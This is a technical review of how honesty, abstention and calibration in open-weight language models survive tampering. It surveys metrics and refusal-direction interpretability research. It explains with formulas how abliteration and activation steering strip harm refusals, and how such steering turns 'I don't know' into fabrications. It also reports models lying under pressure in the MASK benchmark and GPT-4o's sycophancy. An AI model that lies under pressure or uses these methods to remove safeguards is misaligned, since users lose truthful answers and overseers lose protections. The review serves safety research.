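# Tamper resistance of honesty and calibration in open-weight language models

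## Honesty behaviours, how they are measured, and what open weights change

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, picking each piece based on computed probabilities for what should come next. It computes these probabilities from its input using its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model only through an app or a programming interface, while others publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

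Many open-weight language models are trained to behave in ways that make their answers safer to rely on. They reply "I don't know" to some questions, add "I may be wrong" to some answers, and, when asked how sure they are, give a figure that bears some relation to how often they are right. Anyone who has the weights can remove these behaviours deliberately or damage them by accident. Tampering means any change to a released model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt) that alters its trained behaviour, whether or not anyone intends harm. Tamper resistance is how much effort someone with the weights needs to remove a trained behaviour.

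Most work on tamper resistance is about how hard it is to get dangerous help, such as weapon instructions, from a model trained to refuse it. Whether tampering can weaken honesty as easily, or in the same way, is a separate question that needs its own terms and measurements.

### What a download takes out of the developer's hands

The term "open-weight" implies less than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases that developers call open leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The missing parts hardly matter for tampering, because the weights are enough for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples.

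A company that serves a model from its own machines can use separate programs to screen what users type and what the model writes back. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that after release such a company can still update its filters, revoke access, monitor use, or shut the model down. These controls run on the company's computers and aren't part of the model, so they don't apply to a downloaded copy. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that disabling it is trivial for anyone who has the model. The filter is a separate program, so the user can choose not to run it.

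Content filters would probably do little to make a model's answers more honest, because developers build them to catch harmful material and a confidently stated wrong date looks the same as a correct one.

Release is also irreversible. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively sycophantic, a failure of honesty in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Nobody could roll back gpt-oss-120b in this way, because it is an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but copies already downloaded remain, and developers can't make anyone install a corrected version. Any protection for the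 honesty of a downloaded copy therefore has to be in the weights, which the user can change.

### Abstention, hedging, calibration and harm refusal

Abstention is declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge or because the question has no determinate answer. Harm refusal is declining to answer because the request counts as harmful or against policy. The two can sound identical. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of matched questions to pull them apart, and one of their templates asks how to find somebody's phone number. Put a fictional detective into the slot and there is no number to find, so the model should abstain. Put a private individual into it and the number may well exist, but the model should refuse on grounds of privacy. With a public library in the slot it should just answer.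 (Son and colleagues also find that models produce both kinds of "no" through a partly shared internal mechanism.)

Hedging is answering while saying in words that the answer may be wrong. For example, a model asked when Tbilisi got its first electric tram might give a year and add that it is not certain. This differs from a harm refusal because the question is not dangerous and the model answers it. Hedging is also different from safety advice. When asked how much wine is safe with a particular painkiller, many models add advice to see a doctor. That advice warns of a risk to the user but expresses no doubt about whether the answer is true, and a model could stop hedging while still giving safety advice, or the reverse.

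Calibration is agreement between the confidence a model states or assigns and how often it is right. Measuring it requires many answers. If a user asks for the capital of Kazakhstan and a percentage confidence, and the model replies "Astana, 90%", an evaluator can't judge calibration from that reply alone, but can check whether nine in ten of the model's answers given with 90% confidence were right. Harm refusals can be judged individually. If a model refuses to explain how to get into a neighbour's locked flat, an evaluator can check that one refusal against the policy.

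Not all researchers separate refusals due to a lack of knowledge from refusals due to potential harm. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" for both. It says a model may abstain because the question is unanswerable, because the model is not confident enough, or because an answer would conflict with human values. This definition is sensible for designing a chatbot but too broad for studying tampering, since many people want to remove the third kind of abstention and don't object to the first two. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) distinguishes refusals where the model cannot answer from those where it should not, and counts refusals about events after the model's training data ended as "cannot".

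The wording of a refusal often doesn't show which kind it is. "I can't help with that", for example, gives no reason. In the refusal-labelling scheme *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), labellers ignore phrases such as "As an AI" and go by the stated reason closest to the refusal itself. Some experiments detect "I don't know" by searching for set phrases, but a phrase like "I'm not able to" also opens harm refusals. A count of abstentions is therefore meaningful only if the test questions contain nothing that a model might refuse as harmful.

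### Knowing, saying and being right

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang et al., 2024) reduces the competing definitions of an honest model to two abilities. Self-knowledge is the model's internal signal of what it knows and does not know. Self-expression is its readiness to report both that signal and its knowledge truthfully. Accuracy, which is whether an answer is correct, is separate from both.

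If a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and all its internal information points to Sydney, it is inaccurate but has not misreported anything. If it instead answers Canberra when asked plainly, but gives Sydney to a user who insists on Sydney, its accuracy is fine and its self-expression has failed. A model that gives a name and a term of office when asked who was mayor of a town that does not exist has produced a fabrication, a specific false answer for which it had no basis. The answer alone does not show which ability failed. The model may have had no internal signal that the question was unanswerable, or the signal may have been present but not reached the output.

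Open weights let researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property, such as answerability, from a model's activations. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran probes on a model that had started fabricating after fine-tuning on a question-answering task. The probes still separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, so in that case fine-tuning had damaged the model's self-expression but not its self-knowledge. This matters in practice because a suppressed signal should be much easier to restore than a lost one.

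### How developers train a model to say "I don't know"

The basic method is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) had a Llama 2 chat model answer each of 8,000 trivia questions several times, and used the share of correct replies as a proxy for whether the model knew the answer. If the share was above a chosen threshold, they paired the question with one of the model's own correct replies; if it was below, they paired it with a stock apology for not being able to answer. Then they fine-tuned the model on these pairs. In a variant, answers to questions above the threshold also stated a confidence level taken from the same share, so nine correct replies in ten became "about 90% confident". Developers can also reward abstention during reinforcement learning.

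In this recipe, the label "unknown" applies only to a particular model at a particular time. The researchers infer what the model knows from its right and wrong answers, without inspecting its internals, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation.

Training a model to abstain usually makes it too cautious. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which models fine-tuned to abstain declined questions they could have answered. The studies they survey report conflicting results on whether the skill carries over to subjects outside the training examples. Yang and colleagues therefore compare a model's responses before and after training. Their prudence score covers questions that the original model failed or declined and that the trained model still does not get right, and it is the share of these that the trained model declines. Their over-conservativeness score is the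 share of questions the original model answered correctly that the trained model declines.

This method was designed to track a model as it becomes more honest, but it can also track a model becoming less honest. With the released model as "before" and the altered copy as "after", the number of questions that moved from "I don't know" to a wrong answer is the number of false answers that tampering created.

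### Measuring abstention

The simplest measures need one set of unanswerable questions and one set of answerable ones. The abstention rate on the unanswerable questions should be high, and the over-abstention rate on the answerable questions should be low:

$$A_{\text{unans}}=\frac{\text{unanswerable questions declined}}{\text{all unanswerable questions}},\qquad A_{\text{ans}}=\frac{\text{answerable questions declined}}{\text{all answerable questions}}$$

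The gap between them says whether the model discriminates at all:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{unans}}-A_{\text{ans}}$$

Shi and colleagues use "Refusal Δ" to mean the percentage of unanswerable questions a model declines minus the percentage of answerable questions it declines. A model that declines 80 of 100 unanswerable questions and 10 of 100 answerable ones has a Refusal Δ of 70 points. A model that declines every question, or none, has a Refusal Δ of zero.

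Many papers report an F1 score as well or instead. It combines precision (of the questions the model declined, how many were really unanswerable) with recall (of the unanswerable questions, how many it declined):

$$F1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 can reward a model for refusing everything. On a test where half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines every question has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Results from Shi and colleagues, who tried several ways of repairing a model with damaged honesty, seem to show this effect. On questions with false premises, one method raised F1 from 56.5% to 67.1%, which is about what refusing everything would earn. The gap fell from 23 points to 2, meaning the model had nearly stopped distinguishing between the two kinds of question. The same method scored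 48.5% on SelfAware, where 31% of the questions are unanswerable and declining everything would earn about 47%. When a study of tampering reports only F1, it is worth asking for the gap as well.

The other difficulty is deciding what counts as unanswerable. Some tests use one fixed list for every model. SelfAware has 3,369 questions, and the unanswerable ones include philosophical puzzles and matters of pure taste or without scientific consensus. *BeHonest* (2024) draws on it, with questions such as whether humanity will ever discover alien life. For the answerable questions, test makers tend to assume that a model knows what is in Wikipedia, but Li and colleagues warn that this is often untrue. The alternative is to build a separate list for each model by sampling its answers, as in the training recipe above.

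The fixed list has one clear advantage for comparing a model before and after tampering, which is that it doesn't change. A list built from the model's own answers can become outdated, because fine-tuning may change what the model gets right. Evaluators then have to decide which version of the model defines "unknown".

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers must first choose a source for the model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three. The first is the probability the model computes for its own output. This is the product of the probabilities it gave to the successive pieces of the answer, so three pieces at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. The second is verbalised confidence, where the model states a figure such as "80% sure". The third is behaviour, meaning hedges, refusals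 and other signs of doubt. Ordinary users see only the text, not the probabilities. A model can be well calibrated on one source and badly on another, so evidence that the probabilities are intact after tampering does not show that the verbalised confidence is intact.

Whatever the source, a model is calibrated if, among the answers that it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into a number. Sort the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the distance between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and average the distances, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

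$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both calibration error and the Brier score. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 70 are right. If it states 90% confidence every time, all the answers fall into one bin, and the calibration error is $0.90-0.70=0.20$. Each right answer contributes $0.1^2$ to the Brier score and each wrong one $0.9^2$, so the average is $(70\times0.1^2+30\times0.9^2)/100=0.25$. If the model states 70% every time, the calibration error is 0 and the Brier score is $(70\times0.3^2+30\times0.7^2)/100=0.21$.

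| What the model states | Right answers out of 100 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 70 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | 70 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 70 | 0 | 0.17 |

The last row shows why both calibration error and the Brier score are needed. A model that states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time has no calibration error, but it is little help in judging a particular answer because it never indicates which answers are less reliable. The model in the last row does indicate this, and only the Brier score reflects the difference. Another weakness of calibration error is that it depends on how the bins are chosen.

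The column of right answers is the same in every row, so fine-tuning that moved a model from the last row to the first would not change its score on an accuracy benchmark. The score can even rise when a model stops abstaining, because most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note. Suppose a model declines 20 questions out of 100, and after tampering it guesses at all 20 and gets three right. Its accuracy rises by three points, but it also makes 17 false statements that it did not make before.

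Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so it would not change if tampering raised every stated confidence by the same amount.

Developers rarely publish calibration baselines. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports or model cards of nine recent model families, six of them open-weight (DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss and OLMo 3), and found none that reported calibration. They present this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. Still, someone who suspects that an altered copy of one of the open-weight models has become overconfident will usually have to measure the original's calibration first.

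### The MASK test

None of these measures detects a model that has the right answer but gives a different one. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this. Each of its 1,500 items starts from a checkable proposition, for example that the poverty rate in the United States in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, such as a job writing a press statement for a client the truth would embarrass. Separate neutral prompts test the same fact without that pressure. Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions to check whether the answers are consistent.

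If the model's neutral answers agree with each other, they count as its belief $B$, which here means only a consistent answer given without pressure. Another language model then extracts the statement $S$ that the tested model made under pressure. If $S\neq B$, the item counts as a lie. Evasive replies, and items on which the model had no consistent belief, do not count as lies. The honesty score is $1-P(\text{lie})$. Accuracy is measured by comparing $B$ with the truth, so the two scores can change independently. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but somewhat less honest (−0.60). The automatic labels matched human ones in 86% of a 150-item check, so small differences between two versions of a model deserve some caution.

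The early-2025 models in the study often lied under pressure, with rates from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The open-weight Llama 3.1 405B lied 28% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 54%. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, later ran the test on seven smaller open-weight models and report honesty scores between 14.0 and 28.2 out of 100. The two sets of figures should not be plotted on the same chart, because these scores are far below $1-P(\text{lie})$ for any of the larger models, most likely because the paper counted only openly honest replies and gave no credit for evasion.

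Góral and colleagues tried to improve honesty by adding a vector to the models' activations while they ran. This is also tampering, in the neutral sense. Their best method raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 20.8 to 38.0, but a cruder version, also meant to improve honesty, made two of the seven models less honest.

MASK misses two kinds of failure that matter for tampered models. It does not detect fabrication, because a model that invents a mayor for a nonexistent town contradicts no belief. It would also miss a falsehood that someone had retrained a model to assert in every setting. MASK infers a model's beliefs from its answers to neutral prompts, and those answers would contain the falsehood too. Statement and belief would then match, and MASK would classify the model as honest but mistaken.

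### Three kinds of actor

The people who change a model's honesty differ mainly in whether they mean to. The first is the user who fine-tunes a model for a task, such as answering medical exam questions, and makes it less honest by accident. Shi and colleagues studied this case, in which the training examples all contain answers and the model drifts towards always giving one. Özcan and colleagues describe the same pattern for safety training in general, and add that standard evaluations often miss the loss. This user is also the first person harmed, since they will be relying on the model. The usual threat analyses leave them out because they have no hostile purpose. Zhang's profiles of possible adversaries, for instance, deal with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

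The second is the user who removes harm refusals on purpose, by fine-tuning on compliant answers or by deleting the internal direction that drives refusal. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind on the hosting site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, from at least 1,055 producers. Output rose from about 89 new models a month to about 338 once someone had automated the procedure. Other people then compress and repost each model 2.4 times on average, so taking down an original leaves its copies in circulation. Three accounts made 52% of those copies.

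People in this second group want a model that stops refusing requests. Presumably few of them also want it to stop admitting when it doesn't know something, but whether that happens anyway is an empirical question. Because the models are reposted, the answer also matters to people outside the group. Only about a quarter of the producers also redistribute, so the person running a copy has often got it from someone who did not make the change, and nobody is obliged to test whether the model still admits ignorance.

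The third is the attacker who wants a model to deceive, or to sound certain when it should not. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often pass through many hands, and that long supply chains make it easier for a single actor to slip in a harmful behaviour. That behaviour could be a backdoor, which stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. Developers who build on the altered copy inherit the behaviour. The victim is someone other than the attacker, and the attack works only while the victim does not notice it, whereas someone who strips refusals usually advertises the change.

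Safeguards for honesty have to meet a different standard for ordinary users than for attackers. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make removal more laborious. An attacker will keep fine-tuning until the safeguard fails. The same defence may be enough for ordinary users, who aren't trying to remove anything and would welcome help keeping the model honest, because honesty only has to survive an ordinary training run.

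## Whether abstention and harm refusal share one internal mechanism

Removing a model's harm refusals may also make it less likely to abstain by saying "I don't know", depending partly on whether the two behaviours share an internal signal. If they do, deleting that signal should damage abstention too, but abstention should mostly survive if each behaviour has its own. Several groups have measured the overlap in open-weight models, and their results disagree widely.

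### Finding a direction and removing it

A language model processes a prompt in layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every piece of the text, with 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and prompts with something in common tend to be near each other in that space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this to find what separates the requests a model refuses as harmful from the requests it answers. They ran a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, averaged the activations for each set, and took the difference:

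$$\mathbf{r}=\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmless}},\qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}}=\frac{\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}$$

The refusal direction is the model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average activation on harmless ones. Dividing it by its length gives the unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. Subtracting the average activation on answerable questions from the average on unanswerable ones gives an abstention direction.

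Researchers can then alter an activation $\mathbf{x}$ along the direction while the model is running. Adding the direction with strength $m$ pushes the activation towards refusal:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+m\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Subtracting it pushes the other way:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-m\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Projecting it out removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction, and leaves the rest alone:

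$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-(\mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Suppose the refusal direction points along the first axis of a two-dimensional space and an activation is at (3, 4). Adding the direction with strength 2 gives (5, 4), and subtracting it with strength 2 gives (1, 4). Projecting it out gives (0, 4). Subtracting it with strength 5 gives (−2, 4), which is further from refusal than projecting it out can go.

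Adding a direction to a model's activations or subtracting it from them is a form of steering, and projecting it out is direction ablation. Arditi and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, while ablating it suppressed their refusal of harmful ones. Anyone with the weights can edit them to make the ablation permanent, which users call abliteration.

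The usual measure of overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.1 is unlikely to arise by chance.

### Estimates of the overlap

*Two Refusals or One?*, by Aaliyan, gives the lowest estimate of the overlap between the harm refusal direction and the abstention direction for ordinary "I don't know" answers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine between the two averaged 0.049 across all layers and never exceeded 0.183. Ablating the refusal direction in the strongest setting reduced the harm refusal rate from 0.98 to 0.16, while the abstention rate went from 0.82 to 0.88, a change that was not statistically significant. Smaller checks gave cosines of −0.039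 in Qwen3-8B and 0.123 in Gemma-2-9B. Many people run compressed copies of open-weight models, and compression hardly changed the directions. In a 4-bit copy of the Llama model, the abstention direction had a cosine of 0.978 with the original.

Son and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, using the matched questions in which a phone number is nonexistent, private or public depending on whose it is. They computed each direction by comparing questions a model should decline with similarly worded ones it should answer. They tested three released chat models and a version of each that they had trained further to decline both kinds of question. Across these six models, the cosine between the two directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed best. In two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, it was 0.78 and 0.72.

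They also trained probes on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. Probes trained to distinguish harmful requests from their harmless counterparts could also distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones, with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86. Probes trained on unanswerable questions reached only 0.58 to 0.63 on harmful requests, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Cosine similarity can't reveal this asymmetry because it is the same in either order. Son and colleagues suggest that harm refusal relies more on a general signal for declining, while abstention depends more on a later assessment of whether the question has an answer.

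They call this "commit-then-specify". In their account, the model first moves towards declining, and the last few layers then supply the reason. To check what the directions encode, they looked at which words each one makes more likely at the final layer. The component shared by both directions favoured words like "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the directions favoured "presently" on the abstention side and "illegal" and "privacy" on the harm side. So at least part of what the two behaviours share seems to be declining a request, whatever the reason.

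Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) report an intermediate result in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. They separated ambiguous questions from questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and computed a direction for each, as well as one for harm. The prompts in each pair differed in a single slot. For missing knowledge, one prompt might ask who wrote a real novel and the other who wrote an invented one. In Qwen3-4B, the missing-knowledge direction had a cosine similarity of 0.190 with the harm direction and 0.163 with the ambiguity direction. The similarity between the ambiguity and harm directions was only 0.092.

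Subtracting the harm direction changed how the model handled missing knowledge, despite the small cosine of 0.190. In one example, the question was who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. The film has no such character, and the unmodified model wrote in its reasoning that it did not recall one. With the harm direction subtracted, the model named a nonexistent actress, Emily Lacey. Steering with the harm direction also changed abstention rates across the test set, while random directions had no clear effect.

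Some questions have no answer because a formal rule forbids one. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but models sometimes answer that it is 0. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested mathematics and code questions of this kind on 11 models with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. Before the model had written anything, a single direction separated possible from impossible questions with an average AUROC of 0.939, where 0.5 is guessing. Its cosine with the refusal direction averaged 0.087 and never exceeded 0.130 for any model on either subject. The angle between the two directions was already wide in versions of the models without instruction training, so safety training doesn't seem to have caused that gap.

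Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied the widest range of prompts, with eleven categories that a model might decline. Some prompts were harmful, while others were incomplete, had no determinate answer, or asked for things the model can't do. No category isolated a lack of factual knowledge. Cosine similarities between the categories' directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and harm-related categories were closer to one another than to the rest. Using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many simpler features, they found a core of features shared across categories and a longer tail of features specific to one or a few.

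### Why the estimates differ

Different models can't explain much of this. Son and colleagues and Aaliyan both tested Gemma-2-9B, and got 0.711 and 0.123.

The choice of layer explains a little more of the difference. Son and colleagues report the highest cosine at any layer for each model, while Aaliyan's 0.123 comes from the layer that worked best for harm refusal. But even Aaliyan's highest cosine at any layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.183, while Son and colleagues got 0.794 in the closely related Llama-3-8B. Itai and colleagues took each direction from the layer where steering with it worked best. Their 0.190 may be somewhat low because it compares directions from two different layers, and models encode things differently from layer to layer.

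The choice of prompts looks like the main cause. A difference of averages picks up everything that differs between two sets of prompts, including topic and phrasing. Before Du and Hu corrected for this, the cosine between their impossibility direction and the refusal direction averaged 0.240 and reached 0.781 in one case, which is within the range that Son and colleagues found. On average, about 81% of that overlap lay in the part of the activations that mostly reflects what answerable prompts have in common, such as subject and format. After they removed that part, every cosine was low.

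Son and colleagues matched their questions precisely to avoid this problem, but the matching may have introduced another. In the phone-number example, the answerable counterpart to a character in a novel is the Library of Congress, and the harmless counterpart to a named neighbour is the building's management office. Both pairs replace a person with an institution. Any internal difference between people and institutions would therefore appear in both directions and raise the cosine between them, even if the two refusals had nothing else in common. The topics are also mostly sensitive ones, such as malware, stalking and forged documents, so the model may still represent a question about a nonexistent target as partly harmful.

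Their check does not rule this out. They argue that wording alone isn't producing the similarity between the two kinds of refusal, because the questions a model should answer resemble each other even more closely than the questions it should decline. But that comparison uses whole activations, while the directions come from differences between activations. A second set of 125 questions gave a cosine of 0.756, though they derived those questions from a test of harm refusals, which may have the same weakness.

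The cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues report need a different correction. For nearly all their categories, they subtracted the average of harmless prompts drawn from the same pool, and this shared baseline alone could produce some of the overlap. If three groups of prompts have averages equally far from one another, those averages form an equilateral triangle, and the directions from one corner to the other two have a cosine of exactly 0.5, whatever the groups contain. The pattern within their results, with harm-related categories clustering together, is more informative than the absolute size of the cosines.

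Errors can also make a cosine too low. An abstention direction that mostly captures noise or topic will look perpendicular to almost any other direction. Itai and colleagues computed a second set of directions from independently collected, unmatched prompts, and these had consistently weaker effects on the model's behaviour. An abstention direction computed from loosely matched prompts could therefore understate the overlap with harm refusal.

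The studies also define abstention differently. Son and colleagues kept only questions on which all six models behaved as intended, which meant declining in a recognisable way. Du and Hu looked for any sign that the model had treated the question as invalid, and found that the models almost never used phrases such as "I cannot". If much of the shared signal is for producing an apology and a refusal, only the first kind of test would detect it. Running both the trivia questions of Itai and colleagues and the sensitive questions of Son and colleagues through the same model would help a great deal. For now, a large overlap is plausible for abstentions that read like refusals on sensitive topics, but the evidence for it on ordinary factual questions is much weaker.

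### What a cosine predicts about ablation

Suppose that being unanswerable shifts a question's activation by a distance $d$ along the abstention direction $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$, compared with an answerable question. Let $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ be the refusal direction and $\theta$ the angle between the two. Projecting out $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ turns the shift $d\,\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ into

$$d\,(\hat{\mathbf{a}}-\cos\theta\,\hat{\mathbf{r}})$$

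To see how much of the original signal is left, measure this along $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$:

$$d\,(\hat{\mathbf{a}}-\cos\theta\,\hat{\mathbf{r}})\cdot\hat{\mathbf{a}}=d\,(1-\cos^2\theta)$$

Ablation therefore removes a share of the abstention signal equal to the squared cosine. Squaring makes small overlaps tiny:

| Source | Cosine with the refusal direction | Share of the signal that ablation removes |
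|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan, average over layers | 0.049 | 0.2% |
| Du and Hu, impossible questions | 0.087 | 0.8% |
| Itai and colleagues, missing knowledge | 0.19 | 3.6% |
| Son and colleagues, best layer, lowest model | 0.70 | 49% |
| Son and colleagues, best layer, highest model | 0.79 | 62% |

If the estimates at the top of the table are right, abliteration should hardly affect abstention, which fits what Aaliyan saw. If the estimates at the bottom are right, an abliterated model should lose about half or more of its abstention signal. Son and colleagues did not test this, because their steering experiments only added directions.

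Unlike projecting out the refusal direction, subtracting it with strength $m$ changes the reading along the abstention direction by $m\cos\theta$, which depends on the cosine rather than its square. At a cosine of 0.19, this has 19% of the effect of an equally strong push against the abstention direction itself, and a researcher can increase $m$ until the model's text becomes incoherent. Itai and colleagues could therefore turn an abstention into a fabrication at a cosine where ablation would remove under 4% of the signal, so their result doesn't contradict Aaliyan's. Aaliyan's experiment is the closer match for abliterated models, since abliteration is a projection.

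Even for ablation, the squared cosine is only a rough guide to behaviour. It describes the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions, but ablation can also move both groups together. If all of these questions have a component of −10 along the refusal direction, ablation adds 10 along that direction, which at a cosine of 0.19 moves every question 1.9 towards abstention. The gap barely changes, but a model that abstains above some threshold would abstain more often. If the component were +10 instead, the model would abstain less often.

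The calculation also assumes that later layers read the abstention signal along $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$, which they may not. A difference of averages shows where the activations for two groups of prompts differ, but that difference may not determine how the model replies. For example, Du and Hu built another direction from the model's behaviour by comparing impossible questions that it treated as invalid with impossible questions that it answered anyway. This direction had an average cosine of only 0.40 with the one that separates possible from impossible questions. The activations contain the information that a question is impossible, but it often doesn't affect the answer.

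Joad and colleagues' results give another reason for caution about inferring behaviour from the angles between directions. Although their eleven directions were far from identical, adding almost any of them at high strength made the models refuse nearly all requests, including harmless ones. The style of refusal varied with the direction. One produced replies about being a computer program without a body, and another produced moral disapproval. This suggests some shared mechanism, but at a strength where a model refuses every request, the test cannot distinguish similar directions from different ones.

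Ablation separated the categories better. Removing the harm direction suppressed harm refusals but left refusals of incomplete, indeterminate and unsupported requests largely intact, with refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Joad and colleagues also computed one direction from a mixture of all eleven categories, and ablating it turned 70% to 87% of refusals into answers, depending on the model. On the same pooled test, ablating the main harm direction converted only 2% to 14%, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse of harm refusals the paper reports elsewhere. Still, how much an ablation removes depends on which refusals were used to compute the direction, so two abliterated copies of the same model could differ in how often they still say "I don't know".

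### Whether abstention has a removable direction of its own

Results are also mixed for attacks that target abstention directly. Aaliyan found that ablating the abstention direction had only a weak effect, although a probe on the same model's activations distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an accuracy of 1.00 on unseen prompts. The model may carry the signal along several directions, so that removing one leaves enough of the signal for the model to abstain. Alternatively, the probe may have detected something correlated with unanswerable questions, such as their wording, that plays no part in the decision to abstain.

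Itai and colleagues had more success when they subtracted the abstention direction, which at some of the middle layers lowered abstention on ambiguous questions and on questions about invented things. They built their test questions in the same way as the questions they used to find the directions, so the effect might be smaller on other kinds of questions. They also recorded only whether the model abstained, so their results don't show how often it fabricated an answer instead.

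Du and Hu steered along the direction for impossible questions and got a similar result. When they subtracted it in Mistral-7B, the model answered questions it had correctly treated as invalid 38 percentage points more often than with a random direction on mathematics, and 44 points more often on code. The effect was less consistent in other models, and Qwen3-14B didn't respond reliably on mathematics. The effect of subtraction couldn't be measured on questions whose answer was missing from a supplied passage, because the four models almost never abstained on them even without steering.

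Steering can therefore suppress abstention, at least in small models and on test questions that resemble the ones used to find the direction. The evidence that a single ablation can remove abstention is weaker than the evidence for harm refusal, perhaps partly because far fewer people have tried.

Hedging looks easier to control. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) had another language model rate how much doubt each answer expressed, from flat assertion through "I am not sure but" to "I don't know". They subtracted the average activation for questions answered with little doubt from the average for questions answered with a lot. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, adding the resulting direction made answers express more doubt, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction found on one set of trivia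 questions also worked on two other sets.

This direction controls how much doubt the model expresses, which is only loosely tied to how uncertain it is. Ji and colleagues measured the underlying uncertainty by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agreed in meaning. Its correlation with expressed doubt in these models, averaged over the three question sets, was between 0.28 and 0.34. Removing the expressed doubt would thus be a failure of self-expression, like the one Shi and colleagues found with probes in a fine-tuned model, and the uncertainty might still be recoverable from the activations.

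Ji and colleagues used the direction to make models more honest. When a model's sampled answers disagreed more than its wording suggested, they made the wording more doubtful. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions that got a confident wrong answer fell from 32.4% to 22.3%, but refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9% and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. On one of the three question sets, a random direction achieved most of the improvement, so part of the benefit came from disturbing the model at all.

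None of the five comparisons between abstention and harm refusal includes this direction for expressed doubt. Without its cosine with the refusal direction, researchers cannot predict from the geometry whether abliteration makes a model hedge less, so the only way to find out is to test abliterated models.

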